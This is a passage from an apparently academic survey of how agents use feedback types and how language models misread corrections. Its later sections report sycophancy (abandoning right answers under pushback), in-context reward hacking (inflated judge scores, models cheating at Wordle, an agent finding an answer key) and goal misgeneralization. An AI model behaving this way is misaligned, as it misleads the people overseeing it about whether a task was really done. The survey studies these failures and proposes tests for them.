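| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

Learners scored 59 with messages from a teacher who could not see their view, the same as people who played without a teacher. People who saw the values directly scored 168.

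When the teacher shared the learner's view, messages and demonstrations produced almost the same score, but they taught learners different preferences. Pink circles were the most valuable objects for half of the players. Learners who received messages came to prefer pink circles specifically, while those who watched demonstrations came to prefer circles in general. This difference could matter if the next round contained many circles of other colours.

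These results matter for agents because a robot may represent a room through features that its principal cannot see or name, which puts the principal in the same position as the teachers who saw only the values. A person who calls a teal door "blue" has a milder form of this problem. Demonstrations avoid it if the agent can work out which features of the demonstration mattered.

### One demonstration and one attempt

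A demonstration can be ambiguous in a way that a single success or failure would resolve. *Watch, Try, Learn* (Zhou, Jang and colleagues, 2019) tests an agent on such cases. In a simulated scene with a cup on the left and a teapot on the right, the agent watches someone push the cup into the teapot. The objects then swap sides. The agent can't tell whether it should push the cup again or push the object on the left, which is now the teapot. It makes one attempt, is told whether it succeeded, and tries again.

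Zhou and colleagues trained two policies for this:

1. The first policy receives one demonstration and learns to predict the actions in a different demonstration of the same task.
2. They freeze this policy and let it attempt every training task once. A program records whether each attempt succeeded.
3. The second policy receives the demonstration $d$, the attempt $\tau$ and its result $r$, and learns to predict the actions $a^\star$ in another demonstration:

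$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\phi(a^\star\mid s,\,d,\,\tau,\,r)\big].$$

This is close to the objective Lee and colleagues later used for their decision-pretrained transformer. Freezing the first policy matters because the second has to learn from attempts like those it will receive later. If one network made both attempts, every update that improved the second would also change the first.

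The tasks involved pressing buttons, grasping, pushing, and picking up and placing objects. A person in virtual reality recorded 1,536 demonstrations of 768 tasks. The table shows success on 40 test tasks with new objects, for policies that received object positions instead of camera images.

| What the agent receives about the new task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% |
| One demonstration | 30% |
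| One demonstration, one attempt and its result | 42% |
| 1,500 attempts with rewards, which update the weights | 11% |
| 2,500 attempts with rewards, which update the weights | 39% |

The demonstration adds 21 percentage points, and the scored attempt adds another 12. Some of those 12 points may come from what the agent learns from the recording of its attempt, rather than from the score. No condition gave the agent only a scored attempt, so the effect of one without a demonstration was not measured.

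A rough calculation helps to judge the 42%. Suppose both readings of a demonstration are equally common, and the agent picks one at random. A success rate of 30% then means that the agent carries out the right reading 60% of the time. If its attempt fails, it may have chosen the wrong reading or fumbled the right one. By Bayes' rule, the wrong reading is to blame with probability

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times0.4}\approx 0.71.$$

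An agent that keeps its interpretation of the goal after a success and changes it after a failure would succeed on the second attempt 48% of the time. If it could also recognise its own fumbles, it would reach 60%. The trained agent reached 42%, so it makes fairly good use of a single yes-or-no signal, and most of its remaining failures probably come from poor gripper control.

In a simpler task, a demonstrator reached for one of two objects, and the agent had to reach for the same one with an arm that responded differently to commands. The demonstration showed which object to reach for, but the agent could learn how its arm moved only from its own attempt. The agent that used its attempt quickly learned to imitate the demonstrator, while the agent that had only the demonstration struggled. A demonstration is usually the richest source of information about how to do a task, but this depends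 on the demonstrator and the agent having similar bodies.

### Six kinds of simulated feedback under noise

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared more signals in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, but their agents did not adapt in context. For each kind of feedback, they trained a reward model on 10,000 examples and then used it to train an agent by reinforcement learning. Because both steps change weights, the study cannot show which signal an agent could use fastest within an episode, though it does give some evidence about what the signals contain.

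Programs generated all the feedback from the true reward or from expert agents:

| Feedback | How the program produced it | What the reward model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10, based on the reward for up to 50 steps | To predict the score |
| Comparison | The better of two stretches of behaviour | To prefer the better one |
| Demonstration | An expert's behaviour | To prefer it to random behaviour |
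| Correction | An expert's behaviour from the same starting point as the agent's | To prefer it to what the agent did |
| Description | The average reward for a group of similar situations and actions | To predict the average |
| Comparison of descriptions | The better of two such groups | To prefer the better one |

A correction here is an improved movement rather than a phrase. The demonstrations contained the same behaviour as the corrections, so the two signals differed only in what the reward model compared that behaviour with.

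No kind of feedback was best in all ten simulated environments, which were mostly walking robots and highway driving. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions usually did best, and demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. In many environments, other signals matched or beat ordinary comparisons, the standard choice for training language models.

Descriptions did well partly because the program made each one by averaging true rewards over similar situations, which few people could do. The closest human equivalent is a message like "pink circles are worth the most", which needs the shared features that the language teachers in Sumers and colleagues' work relied on.

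Metz and colleagues then added noise to the feedback. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost much of their agreement with the true reward, while those trained on descriptions were more stable. Models trained on demonstrations agreed less with the true reward even without noise, and noise affected them less. Moderate noise in corrections sometimes improved the agents, perhaps because it kept the reward model from relying on tiny differences between nearly equal attempts.

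This ranking depends on how much noise each signal received. The program added noise to ratings by changing the score and to demonstrations by changing the recorded positions and movements, so the same noise setting may not represent an equally careless person in both cases. The noise was also random, whereas people's errors are often systematic, as when trainers praise too much.

An agent can act well on an inaccurate idea of the reward, a result that should carry over to in-context adaptation. In a simulation of a humanoid robot, agents came close to expert performance with reward models that agreed poorly with the true reward, particularly those trained on demonstrations. In a simulation of a four-legged robot, the agent did badly even though its reward model agreed well with the true reward. The humanoid result fits Skalse and colleagues' analysis of what demonstrations leave undetermined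 about the reward. Their analysis concerns the data, so it applies to any learner.

Combining the signals gave mixed results. Averaging all six reward models worked as well as the best single model for one running robot, but no better than a typical single model for a walking robot. The signals contain different information, but simple averaging does not reliably use it.

### What a critic has to know

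Experiments with language models can vary the feedback while the weights stay fixed. *Seq@K* tests 16 models on seven sets of tasks. A model usually gets five attempts and receives feedback after each failure. The most demanding comparison uses tasks that require expert knowledge. In one task, the model reviews material for a podcast, and a grader checks the review against 18 requirements. These include flagging sweeping statements about groups of people and refusing to rewrite content that raises serious ethical concerns.

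The table shows the share of requirements failed on the first attempt that the model met in its best later attempt. The figures pool five of the models, with 30 tasks each.

| What the model received after a failure | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it started again from the original task | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the verdict that it had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model that had not seen the grading criteria | 36.8% |
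| A critique by a model that had seen them | 73.8% |

The first row controls for extra attempts. Neither the verdict nor the uninformed critique did clearly better than this control, and the difference between the verdict and the control could be due to chance.

The verdict helped so little because it added little information. On these tasks, the five models passed at most 7% of the time on their first attempt, so a verdict of failure was predictable and carried at most 0.1 bits of information. It also did not identify the failed requirements.

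The critic's knowledge made a large difference, but in the last row the style of critique also changed for two of the models. Their informed critic gave direct instructions, while their uninformed critic asked questions. For the other three models, both critics asked questions and repair rates still rose from 31–44% to 70–75%, so the style of critique does not explain the result.

The effect of an uninformed critique also varied by model, which the average does not show. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 37% of failed requirements when it started again and 26% when it used the uninformed critique. For Gemini 3 Flash, the same comparison showed a rise from 31% to 42%. With 30 tasks per model, these differences may be partly noise.

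A pass-or-fail verdict was more useful in programming. The table gives the share of HumanEval Pro programming problems solved within five attempts.

| Model | Independent attempts | Verdict after each failure | Details of failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

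The verdict raised Sonnet's score by 26 points on this set and by 17 on MBPP Pro, a similar one, but hardly helped DeepSeek or Qwen. A capable model that knows its program has failed can look for the bug itself, whereas it is much harder to guess which of 18 requirements an unseen grader found missing.

In the last column, the model saw the input, its own output and the correct output for up to two failed tests. This feedback is partly a correction and partly a demonstration, because a correct output is a small example of the wanted behaviour. It helped every model the most, but the gap between the best and worst model was 52 points, compared with 11 for independent attempts.

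Good feedback therefore does not guarantee a good revision. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 842 revisions from the programming, expert-knowledge and instruction-following tasks by how many of the feedback's requests they met. It judged that 22% met none, 34% met some and 44% met all. A second model agreed with these labels 80% of the time, though less often on the expert-knowledge tasks. In the programming tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to its previous attempt, while Sonnet and Gemini never resubmitted the same program.

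A revision could meet every request and still fail by breaking a requirement that the previous attempt had passed. Over four attempts at the podcast task, GPT-5.2 went from failing four requirements to failing one, which concerned sweeping statements about groups. Its fifth attempt fixed this but offered rewrites where it should have refused, so it failed a requirement that it had passed on the previous two attempts. A correction usually describes only what is wrong, so the agent has to infer what to preserve.

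Replacing the earlier attempts in the agent's input with a summary lowered success by 14 points on medical questions and by 6 on the expert-knowledge tasks, with little change in programming. A summary may leave out details the agent needs for its next revision.

Models that gained more from extra independent attempts did not tend to gain more from feedback (the correlation was −0.08 over 26 pairings of a model with a task set). The sample is small, but the result agrees with what Cupiał and colleagues found for hints.

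### Examples and critiques on the same questions

Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, compared examples alone with examples plus critiques in six language models whose weights stayed fixed. A model first answers a set of practice questions. Another copy of the model then receives each correct answer and writes a critique that restates the answer, explains why the model was right or wrong, and draws a general lesson. For each test question, the system finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them in the model's input, with or without their critiques.

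Across seven sets of questions, correct answers alone raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average compared with no examples. Answers with critiques raised it by 7.6 points, and a summary of advice from all the critiques brought the gain to 8.1.

Four of the seven sets resemble tasks with a hidden goal, because the model has to predict which of two games, books, anime series or films a particular user would prefer without having that user's tastes in advance. The two options are equally popular, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table averages the paper's results over these four sets.

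| Model | No examples | Five examples | Five examples with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six | 53.9% | 59.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.5% | 55.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 69.2% | 69.5% |

The critic knows nothing about the user except the answers, so its critiques can only make the information in those answers easier to use, not add to it. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, learned almost nothing from the bare answers but a good deal from the same answers with explanations. GPT-5 apparently worked out the explanations itself. In line with this, Hassell and colleagues found that critiques cut the amount of reasoning that models wrote before answering by about a third.

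*No Need for Explanations* (2025) reports that a language model shown wrong answers next to correct ones on reasoning problems could infer good explanations of the mistakes without being given any. Explanations may therefore matter less as models improve, at least when they only spell out what the examples already imply. They may still matter when the principal knows something the examples do not show, as the critic who had seen the grading criteria did.

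A training experiment separates feedback from demonstrations more sharply. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had small language models practise as customer-service agents and as shoppers in a simulated online store. An expert model marked each mistake, wrote a critique and supplied the action it would have taken instead. Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned the small models on different parts of this material. The table shows average success across four models and the two environments.

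| Training material for each mistake | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No training | 42.8% |
| The corrected action | 51.2% |
| The mistake, followed by the corrected action | 52.5% |
| The mistake, followed by the critique | 57.4% |
| The mistake, followed by the critique and the corrected action | 59.5% |

Critiques alone outperformed corrected actions alone in all eight combinations of model and environment. A corrected action is a one-step demonstration that shows what to do in one situation, while a critique can include the rule behind it, such as a policy that requires checking the customer's identity first. However, critiques are also longer and may mention the right action in passing, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

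This study, like Metz and colleagues', updates the models' weights and gives the trained models no critiques during testing. Its finding that an explanation contains useful information that a corrected action lacks should still apply to agents that read feedback in context. The study also agrees with *Seq@K* about what the teacher needs. When the expert could no longer see the correct actions and grading criteria, success in the customer-service tasks fell by an average of 7.5 points across three models.

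Zeng and colleagues also trained the three smaller models on complete recordings of the expert at work. In customer service, the recordings worked better than critiques for two of the models and worse for the third. In the online store, training on recordings lowered success rates to between 15% and 19%, below the models' performance before training, because the models kept searching for products until they ran out of turns. A drop this large suggests a problem with the set-up, so it doesn't show that demonstrations are useless for shopping. For the two models that did better with recordings in customer service, a mixture of recordings and critiques worked best.

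### The signals side by side

In the table below, "measured" means at least one experiment supports the entry, though for some entries the only experiments used simulated teachers or learners whose weights changed. "Argued" means the entry follows from a definition or calculation.

| Signal | What it reveals about the goal | What it reveals about the method | What the teacher must be able to do | What stays ambiguous |
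|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language correction | A general rule, if teacher and learner describe the scene in the same terms (measured) | The next step or the size of an adjustment, if the phrase names it (measured) | Know the criteria and put the fault into words the learner can interpret (measured) | How far the phrase applies beyond the attempt it corrects, and what to leave unchanged (argued) |
| Scalar feedback | Whether an attempt met the goal, which can settle a question that a demonstration left open (measured) | Nothing directly; some models can find the fault themselves in programming (measured) | Recognise a good attempt without knowing how to produce one (argued) | Whether +1 means "right" or "better than before" (measured) |
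| Preference comparison | The person's tastes, after several choices (measured) | Only that one attempt worked better than the other (argued) | Judge both attempts accurately, which some small models could not do (measured) | How much better the winner was, and which part of it mattered (argued) |
| Demonstration | One instance of the goal, from which people often infer too simple a rule (measured) | A complete route, but less if the learner's body works differently (measured) | Perform the task, even without sharing the learner's view of the scene (measured) | Which features of the behaviour to copy, such as the same object or the same side (measured) |

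## How trained agents misread feedback

Most feedback fits more than one goal, so no agent can avoid every misreading. But agents also make errors that a careful reading of the same feedback would rule out. Most measurements of these errors come from language models that adapt in context without meta-training on feedback, so they are better evidence of the errors such training needs to correct than of those that remain afterward.

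### Repeating the action that failed

When a tool call fails, the software that runs a language model usually adds the call and its error message to the model's input and lets it try again. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan measured whether this record makes the model less likely to repeat the call. If $C$ is the input before the attempt, $a$ the failed action and $o$ the error message, the corrective gain is

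$$G=\log\pi(a\mid C)-\log\pi(a\mid C,a,o).$$

A positive gain means the record makes the agent less likely to repeat a failed action. Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on office tools such as a calendar, and three of them on program repair. The gain was negative for every model tested in each setting. On average, the record made each token (a word or part of a word) of the failed action about 2.8 times as likely as before.

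Gumaan also compared four possible tool calls, one of them correct. The failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after. The final share ranged from 0.25 for Llama 3.2 1B to 0.88 for the smallest model. When the models always wrote the most likely next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly on 19% of the items, which they never did before the failure.

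To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement $o_0$, such as "Call recorded". This splits the rise in log-probability into two parts:

$$-G=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(a\mid C,a,o_0)}{\pi(a\mid C)}}_{\text{copying}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(a\mid C,a,o)}{\pi(a\mid C,a,o_0)}}_{\text{meaning}}.$$

The copying term is the effect of merely having the call in the input, and the meaning term is the additional effect of the error message. If the models used the message well, the meaning term would be strongly negative. With the office tools, copying accounted for 83% of the rise, and the meaning term was small and positive, perhaps because the messages repeat the names of the tool and the argument. In program repair, the messages pushed the models slightly away from the failed program, but the copying effect was far stronger.

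Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks and varied what the software did after a failure.

| What the software did | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a short description of the error | 16% | 33% |
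| Blocked the exact text of failed calls | 8% | 42% |
| Deleted the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |

With so few tasks, only the effects of blocking and deleting on repetition are clear. Deleting the attempt backfired because the model had the same input as before and, with no randomness in its choices, wrote the same call again. The instruction didn't measurably reduce repetition, but the model solved more tasks with it, for reasons Gumaan leaves open.

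When Gumaan measured probabilities on fixed histories, replacing the failed call with a description removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that the attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call, not from the wording of the description. None of the remedies that reduced repetition helped the model solve more tasks. In one run with blocking, the model kept the failed call and added pieces of the error message to it.

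When a model samples its answers at random, a fresh start works better than showing it the failed attempt alone. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) took 290 cases in which a small code model had failed a programming task eight times, and gave it four more attempts under each of several conditions. Fresh attempts solved 26 cases, but attempts that included the failed program solved only 8. Adding meaningless bullet points to the failed program raised this to 11, and adding facts from the failed tests raised it to 26, the same as fresh attempts. The advantage of the facts over the meaningless text is less certain, because it reversed in a small second sample.

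Neither study tested a model above 1.7 billion parameters. Within each family, Gumaan's larger models showed a weaker effect, mainly because they copied less. If this trend continued, the effect would disappear somewhere between 20 and 79 billion parameters, depending on which model one leaves out, but Gumaan rejects this extrapolation as a prediction. Larger models sometimes repeat rejected answers too, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with its differential equation. It first generated an argument that its answer was right, so copying may not have been the cause.

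### Using only part of the feedback

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a hint with access to the correct answer and, where one existed, the full solution. A filter masked the final answer in the hints. The researchers compared each model's accuracy with the accuracy it would reach if it made full use of the feedback.

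The models improved quickly over the first two to four attempts and then levelled off below the target. On maths problems from AIME 2024, even the best models ended 15 to 25 points short. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they ended 3 to 8 points short. Another model, o4-mini, labelled the cause of failure for the questions that Claude 3.7 never solved, and its labels matched those of human annotators 96% of the time. Depending on the task, it attributed between 63% and 100% of these failures to resistance to clear, accurate feedback.

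"Resistance" may be too strong a word for some of these cases, since a model that understands a hint but makes an algebra mistake would also count as resisting. Multiple-choice questions give stronger evidence of resistance, because models often kept choosing the same one or two options after learning that they were wrong. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that simply eliminated each rejected answer would be right by its fourth attempt.

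Making the models' answers more random hardly helped. Drawing 25 answers and discarding those that had already failed helped more, though accuracy stayed below the target. Jiang and colleagues found no sign that overconfidence, familiarity with the topic or the length of the reasoning explained the problem. Different models got stuck on different questions. They suggest training models to use feedback, as RL²F does.

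Newer models do better but still miss some feedback. Klissarov and colleagues found that GPT-5 gained more from hints than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even on HardMath2, where their first answers were about equally good. Both models left many problems unsolved. In one test in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed 89% of the problems the feedback pointed out, and a small one fixed 53%. Neither study calculates a target like the one in *Feedback Friction*, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from misreading feedback and how much from task difficulty.

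### Applying a correction too widely or too narrowly

Suppose the principal corrects an agent's letter to a client in London with "use British spelling", and the next letter goes to Boston. The correction could apply only to the London letter, to all British clients or to everything the agent writes.

Meta-training on a fixed goal does little to prepare an agent for a goal that changes during an episode. In Co-Reyes and colleagues' building environment, the goal never changes within an episode, so every correction stays valid until the end and the agent has no chance to learn when a correction stops applying.

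*RLVF* (2024) measures how strongly a model follows verbal feedback where it applies, and how much the model's behaviour changes where it doesn't. With existing methods, better compliance came with more spillover into unrelated requests. The paper's method, C3PO, adjusts the weights while holding behaviour steady on requests that the feedback doesn't cover. It greatly reduced the spillover and reduced compliance only slightly.

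The opposite error appears in *TellOnce* (2026), which draws on 32 long transcripts of one user's work with coding agents over about two months. The transcripts contain 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction from the user. One of the user's complaints was "You left debug files again." These are selected cases from one person, so they don't show how common the error is. The agent may also have lost access to the correction, which would be a failure of memory rather than interpretation. *TellOnce* separates the two by giving the agent the user's preference directly and checking whether it complies.

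*Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes a similar check for systems that look up documents before they answer. After a correction, the check measures the system's accuracy on other questions that the correction should also settle. A system that has only memorised the corrected answer will do badly on them.

An agent can also ask how far a correction applies, for example, "Should I do this for American clients too?" The principal can answer in one word and settle what the original correction left open. Cook and colleagues' Q-priming shows that training can make clarifying questions more common, although their student asked about missing details of a problem, not about the scope of a correction.

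### Yielding to a mistaken correction

People sometimes correct an answer that was right. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model goes along with a user against the evidence, but changing an answer after an objection isn't always a mistake. Suppose an agent is right 66% of the time, and its principal objects to 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer was right is

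$$\frac{0.66\times0.1}{0.66\times0.1+0.34\times0.8}\approx 20\%.$$

The agent should then usually look for another answer. If the principal objects to right and wrong answers equally often, the objection carries no information and the chance stays at 66%.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tested this uninformative kind of objection on small open models. Each model answered a multiple-choice question and then received the same challenge whether or not its answer was right: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then wrote a reply of limited length and gave a final answer. The table covers general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and school science questions (ARC).

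| Model and questions | Reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

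With initial accuracy $a$, a share $k$ of right answers abandoned and a share $c$ of wrong answers repaired, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta=(1-a)\,c-a\,k.$$

The challenge therefore helps when initial accuracy $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold is 76%, and the model started at 66%, so the challenge helped. OLMo-2 started at 76.6% on ARC, slightly above its threshold of 74.2%, and lost a little accuracy, though the loss could be chance. A study that counts only the right answers a model abandons would miss most of the challenge's effect.

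*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less favourable result than Lee's, finding that empty challenges lead models to abandon correct answers but not to correct wrong ones. Shorter replies could explain the difference, but so could other differences between the experiments. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks fix the wording of the challenge, the number of turns and whether the user names another answer, without testing how much these choices matter.

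In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), all three models gave in more often when the user stated a wrong opinion over several rounds than when the user stated it once. Repetition by the same person adds little evidence, so this is a clear misreading. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that wrong suggestions lowered accuracy for every model configuration it tested, and that step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection.

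### Whether training on corrections makes models yield more

Klissarov and colleagues left open whether RL²F encourages sycophancy, and their training procedure gives some reason for concern. The student is corrected only after wrong answers, so every success after the first turn involves a change of answer, and the student never practises defending a right answer against a mistaken objection. However, it is rewarded for changing its answer only if the new one is correct.

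None of the studies discussed here compares how often models yield before and after training on corrections, so the evidence is indirect. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of their ordinary training. The models answered maths and medical questions, then received up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals. The table shows how often they gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

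| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Instruction training made all three models yield less, and preference training then raised the rate in only one. The models were therefore prone to yielding before anyone rewarded them for pleasing people. In contrast, agreement with users' stated opinions on subjects such as politics rose in all three models during instruction training.

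Preference training can still make sycophancy worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this happens when sycophantic answers are over-represented among high-reward answers. Whether this condition holds depends on the data, which may be why Yang and colleagues found mixed results. If the same logic applies to RL²F, it could make sycophancy worse when conversations in which the model changes its answer are over-represented among the rewarded ones.

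Accepting right corrections and resisting wrong ones are at least partly separate skills. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) scores them separately for models that process audio. On spoken maths problems, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was both harder to mislead and easier to correct than most other open models. But more forceful feedback could make a model respond more to both right and wrong corrections.

Some methods that stop a model from abandoning right answers under pushback also make it less likely to correct wrong ones. Lee added a fixed pattern to Qwen3-4B's internal activity, which stopped the model from abandoning right answers but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model had to answer without reasoning in that test, and Lee found signs that abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones become separate behaviours when a model can reason at length.

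*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a model to answer as it would if the user had not suggested a wrong answer. The sycophancy tests measure how often the model picks the suggested answer and how accurate it is on ordinary questions. A model could do well on both and still ignore a user's valid correction.

In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), advice-giving models first formed their own judgement and could then engage more openly with the user's view without giving in to it. This makes sense for questions the model can judge for itself. It is less useful when the correction concerns what the principal wants, because the principal normally knows that better.

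A direct remedy for RL²F would be to have the simulated teacher object to some right answers and to reward the student for keeping them. The mix of valid and false objections would have to resemble that in real users' corrections, since a student that receives too many false objections would learn to ignore valid ones.

### Seeking approval instead of the goal

An agent can often please its principal by yielding, or by doing anything else that raises a score. Reward hacking means improving a measured score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. The term usually refers to behavior in training, but an agent can also reward hack in context. The walkers that collected praise in positive reward cycles are a simple case.

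In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 edit 23 college application essays over five rounds. A second copy of the model, acting as judge, gave each version written comments and a score from 1 to 10. Human readers scored the same essays by the same criteria. The judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. The gap between the two was smaller with GPT-4.

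A third copy of the model, which saw each essay without the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer significant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. The essays therefore did not contain a trick that raised the model's scores in general. Part of the problem was that the judge gave higher scores over a shared conversation. Giving the judge a separate context is a simple remedy.

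Later work found agents that exploit their environment more directly. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) claims in its title that in-context reinforcement learning can make honest models reward hack. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, remembered the earlier games and could cheat to find the hidden solution. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before they discovered this, and two other models never cheated. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. This suggests that the models learned the trick in context, although the runs with cheating may also have been the ones most prone to it from the start.

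The outer loop may strengthen this tendency, because meta-training often uses reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports an experiment in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in its tasks 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version of it with further reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. This comparison covers only one pair of models.

An agent can also raise its score by changing only its wording. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent whose score from a language-model judge rose while its precision at finding defects did not change.

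### Following a bad example

Agents can also misread demonstrations, and can look very competent while doing so. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. It can observe the reward it gets for each correct sphere and the penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order sometimes accompanied the agent, which learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

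The researchers then paired the agent with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following it, received repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. The feedback it needed was in its input throughout, but no partner in training had ever been wrong, so following the partner had earned as much reward as visiting the spheres in the right order.

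Training with an error-free teacher produces the same weakness, and the proposed remedy is similar. Shah and colleagues relay a suggestion from the agent's developers to train it with a wider range of partners so that it learns when to follow, but warn that developers can't easily anticipate all the variety an agent will need.

Examples in a prompt can mislead a language model in a similar way. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. When asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model replied "What's 6?" Every example included questions, and the model treated asking them as part of the task.

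### What the principal can see

A principal can correct only the errors that they notice.

| Misreading | What the principal sees | What it takes to notice the error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the failed action | The same output again | A glance |
| Using part of the feedback | A revised attempt | Checking each requested change |
| Applying a correction too narrowly | An old fault in a new task | Remembering the earlier correction |
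| Applying a correction too widely | An odd choice in an unrelated task | Knowing what the agent would otherwise have done |
| Yielding to a mistaken correction | Agreement | Finding out that the correction was wrong |
| Seeking approval | Better scores | An independent check of the result |
| Following a bad example | Skilful imitation | Checking the result, not the resemblance |

Repetition tends to annoy the principal, who will probably give more feedback. Yielding and approval-seeking satisfy the principal instead, so the agent receives praise or silence, and both seem to confirm that it understood.

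The tone of a reply is a poor guide to whether the model has changed its answer. In Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 7B opened about 80% of its replies to the challenge on MMLU with a concession such as "You're right", but it gave up only 20% of its right answers.

### Tests for misreading

Withholding the feedback shows how much of an improvement depends on it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, the large model fixed 89% of problems when it received feedback and 70% when it didn't, so the feedback accounts for only 19 percentage points. The small model fixed 53% with feedback and 26% without it. This test doesn't show whether the agent used the content of the feedback or merely reacted to receiving some.

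Neutral feedback helps separate the two. Gumaan's "Call recorded" and İşcan's meaningless bullet points both keep the form of the feedback but remove its content. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tests warnings in a similar way, making the same intervention with and without the warning text. For one type of intervention, removing the text improved Qwen3-8B's results but harmed GLM-4.7's.

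Contradictory feedback tests whether an agent evaluates the corrections it receives. In one version of the test, the agent gets a true correction after each wrong attempt and a false correction after each right one. Half of the attempts are wrong, so an agent that always accepts the correction ends up right half the time, as does one that never accepts it, and an agent can do better only by judging which corrections are true.

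To check whether an agent has misread the scope of a correction, a tester can follow the correction with one task that it should cover and one that it should not. To catch approval-seeking, a tester can include a task that no honest agent could pass. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents that reported a perfect score on such a task revealed that they had found the answer key.

When only the principal knows the goal, the agent can't check a correction against the task, but it can compare it with earlier corrections. Suppose the principal names the right one of eight rooms 90% of the time and otherwise names a wrong room at random. If the principal says "blue", "blue" and then "green", the agent should be 98% sure that the blue room is right. An agent that treats each correction as a new command will go to the green room. That would be the right choice if the principal had changed their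 mind, so tests should also include episodes in which the goal changes and the principal says so.
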